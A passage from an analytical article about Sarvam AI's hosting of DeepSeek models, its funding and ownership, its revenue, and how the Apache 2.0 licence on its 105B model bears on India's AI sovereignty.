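**Private GPUs.** Raghavan said the chips were "entirely funded by private money", according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). The government supports the company's account, denying that Sarvam misused the Mission's help and calling the commercial services separate, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). The government isn't neutral, since it chose Sarvam and may become a shareholder. Still, the June funding makes Raghavan's claim plausible, and purchase or rental records could confirm it.

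If Sarvam hosts DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, DeepSeek doesn't receive customers' requests, as it would if they used its service in China. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data to China by themselves. But an Indian host can still leak data. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell prompts and answers from AI services for about $1,000 per terabyte, and warn that India has no mature security standard for such services. A bank should ask how long Sarvam keeps requests and who can read them, as well as where the servers are. Local hosting also doesn't remove any political bias that a model's developer trained into it.

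Serving the model from India reduces delay for Indian users by avoiding a round trip to the United States, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. This helps on a phone call but hardly matters for a task with 30 seconds of reasoning. The advantage disappears if a rival also serves the model from India.

The upgraded 105B is the best evidence that Sarvam is still training its own models. Sarvam released it six days after Token Factory, and would have had little reason to do so if it had given up on its own models. The trillion-parameter model would be much stronger evidence, but it is still only planned.

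Kumar told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by Business Standard, that selling tokens helps pay for the expensive work of building models. Sarvam reported serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone, which would bring in about $43 million a year at that model's blended price. If customers mostly resend cached text, as a typical support agent does, revenue would be closer to $2.4 million. The original Sarvam model's six-month GPU bill was $26.6 million, so the higher figure would more than cover it and the lower would cover less than a tenth. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of running the GPUs that serve the tokens.

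Sarvam therefore has a fairly strong defence against the charge of misuse. But whether the public is getting what it paid for depends on what the company promised. If the agreement were published, outsiders could check whether it requires further models and whether it limits the sale of foreign ones.

### Who owns Sarvam, and whether it can keep up

HCLTech, an Indian company, provided $150 million of the $234 million that Sarvam raised in June. If the $1.5 billion valuation includes the new money, HCLTech bought about 10% of Sarvam. Other backers include Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, two American venture capital firms. The Free Press Journal links the valuation to a planned $300 million round, so Sarvam may still be raising the rest. Business Standard dates the valuation to April, probably because investors had agreed on it before Sarvam announced the deal.

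American investors could influence Sarvam's strategy or support a sale, depending on their voting rights and board seats, but investing doesn't automatically give them control of the model. Neither they nor a new owner could take back weights that Sarvam has already released.

Money is a more immediate problem than ownership. Anthropic was valued at $1.8 trillion when it went public in November, according to Business Standard, or 1,200 times Sarvam's valuation. If the trillion-parameter model needed ten times the computing power of the original programme at the same hourly price, it would cost about $266 million, more than Sarvam raised in June. The actual cost could be well below that, because active parameters may grow much less than total parameters and newer chips do more work per rupee, but Sarvam still can't afford many failed attempts.

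*Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a strategy of competing by making local languages and deployment part of the product. This looks sensible for customers such as UIDAI, the agency that runs India's Aadhaar identity system. According to the Press Information Bureau, UIDAI plans to run a custom Sarvam system on its own premises in ten Indian languages. A general chatbot that runs only in a foreign company's cloud can't meet the on-premises requirement.

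Bordoloi thinks India shouldn't try to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race costs too much and moves too fast. He points instead to the early internet, when India built a large services industry on technology from elsewhere. Token Factory fits that approach better than the trillion-parameter model. But a service built on other developers' models depends on those developers continuing to release good ones under open licences.

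In February, Raghavan told Business Today (2026) that offering expensive foreign AI for free amounts to "dumping", meaning selling below cost to drive out local competitors. Sarvam's own introductory prices may also be below cost, which would make this complaint somewhat inconsistent. Raghavan also said the government should be an early customer for Indian alternatives. Public contracts would give Sarvam steadier income than one-off subsidies, but they would also protect it from competition, so ministries should still test its model against others on their own tasks.

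### What the open licence secures

Several organisations could withdraw something that users of the model rely on, but none of them could withdraw everything.

| Who | What they could withdraw | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Its hosted service, or open licences for future models | Copies of the current weights |
| Hugging Face, an American company | The main download page | Copies that users have saved elsewhere |
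| Nvidia or the US government | New chips and perhaps software updates | Chips already in India |
| Sarvam's investors | Money for the next model | The current model |
| The Indian government | Subsidised computing power | The current model on private hardware |

Apache 2.0 gives users a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence, as long as they follow its terms. If Sarvam closed, changed its strategy or sold itself to a foreign company, another Indian company could still host the same weights and charge for the service. Universities could study the model, and a state government could train it further for its own language.

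This protection was not certain from the start. Outlook Business reports that Sarvam promised to open its models after public pressure from people including Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify. Chopra asked why a taxpayer-supported project should stay closed when privately funded start-ups were releasing their models.

The licence gives foreigners the same rights as Indians, and CIOL reports that some observers doubt whether a model with public weights can be sovereign at all. That depends on whether sovereignty means exclusive control or secure access. India doesn't have exclusive control of Sarvam-105B-1711, because it can't stop foreign companies from using it. It does have secure access, which no foreign company can take away and which usually matters more to a school, a bank or a ministry.

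The weights alone would not be enough to replace Sarvam, because a successor could fine-tune them but would lack the training data and the team's experience. Repeating the original six months of computing would cost about ₹247 crore at the same prices, excluding data and staff. Developers could keep the current model useful for some time, but without new pre-training it would gradually fall behind newer models.

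The licence also helps only if someone keeps a working copy of the model. The government's AIKosh repository is the obvious place for one, but its Sarvam AI entry lists a file size of zero. A ministry that relies on the model should store the weights, the tokeniser, the settings and a tested version of the serving software on its own machines, and check once a year that the model still runs.
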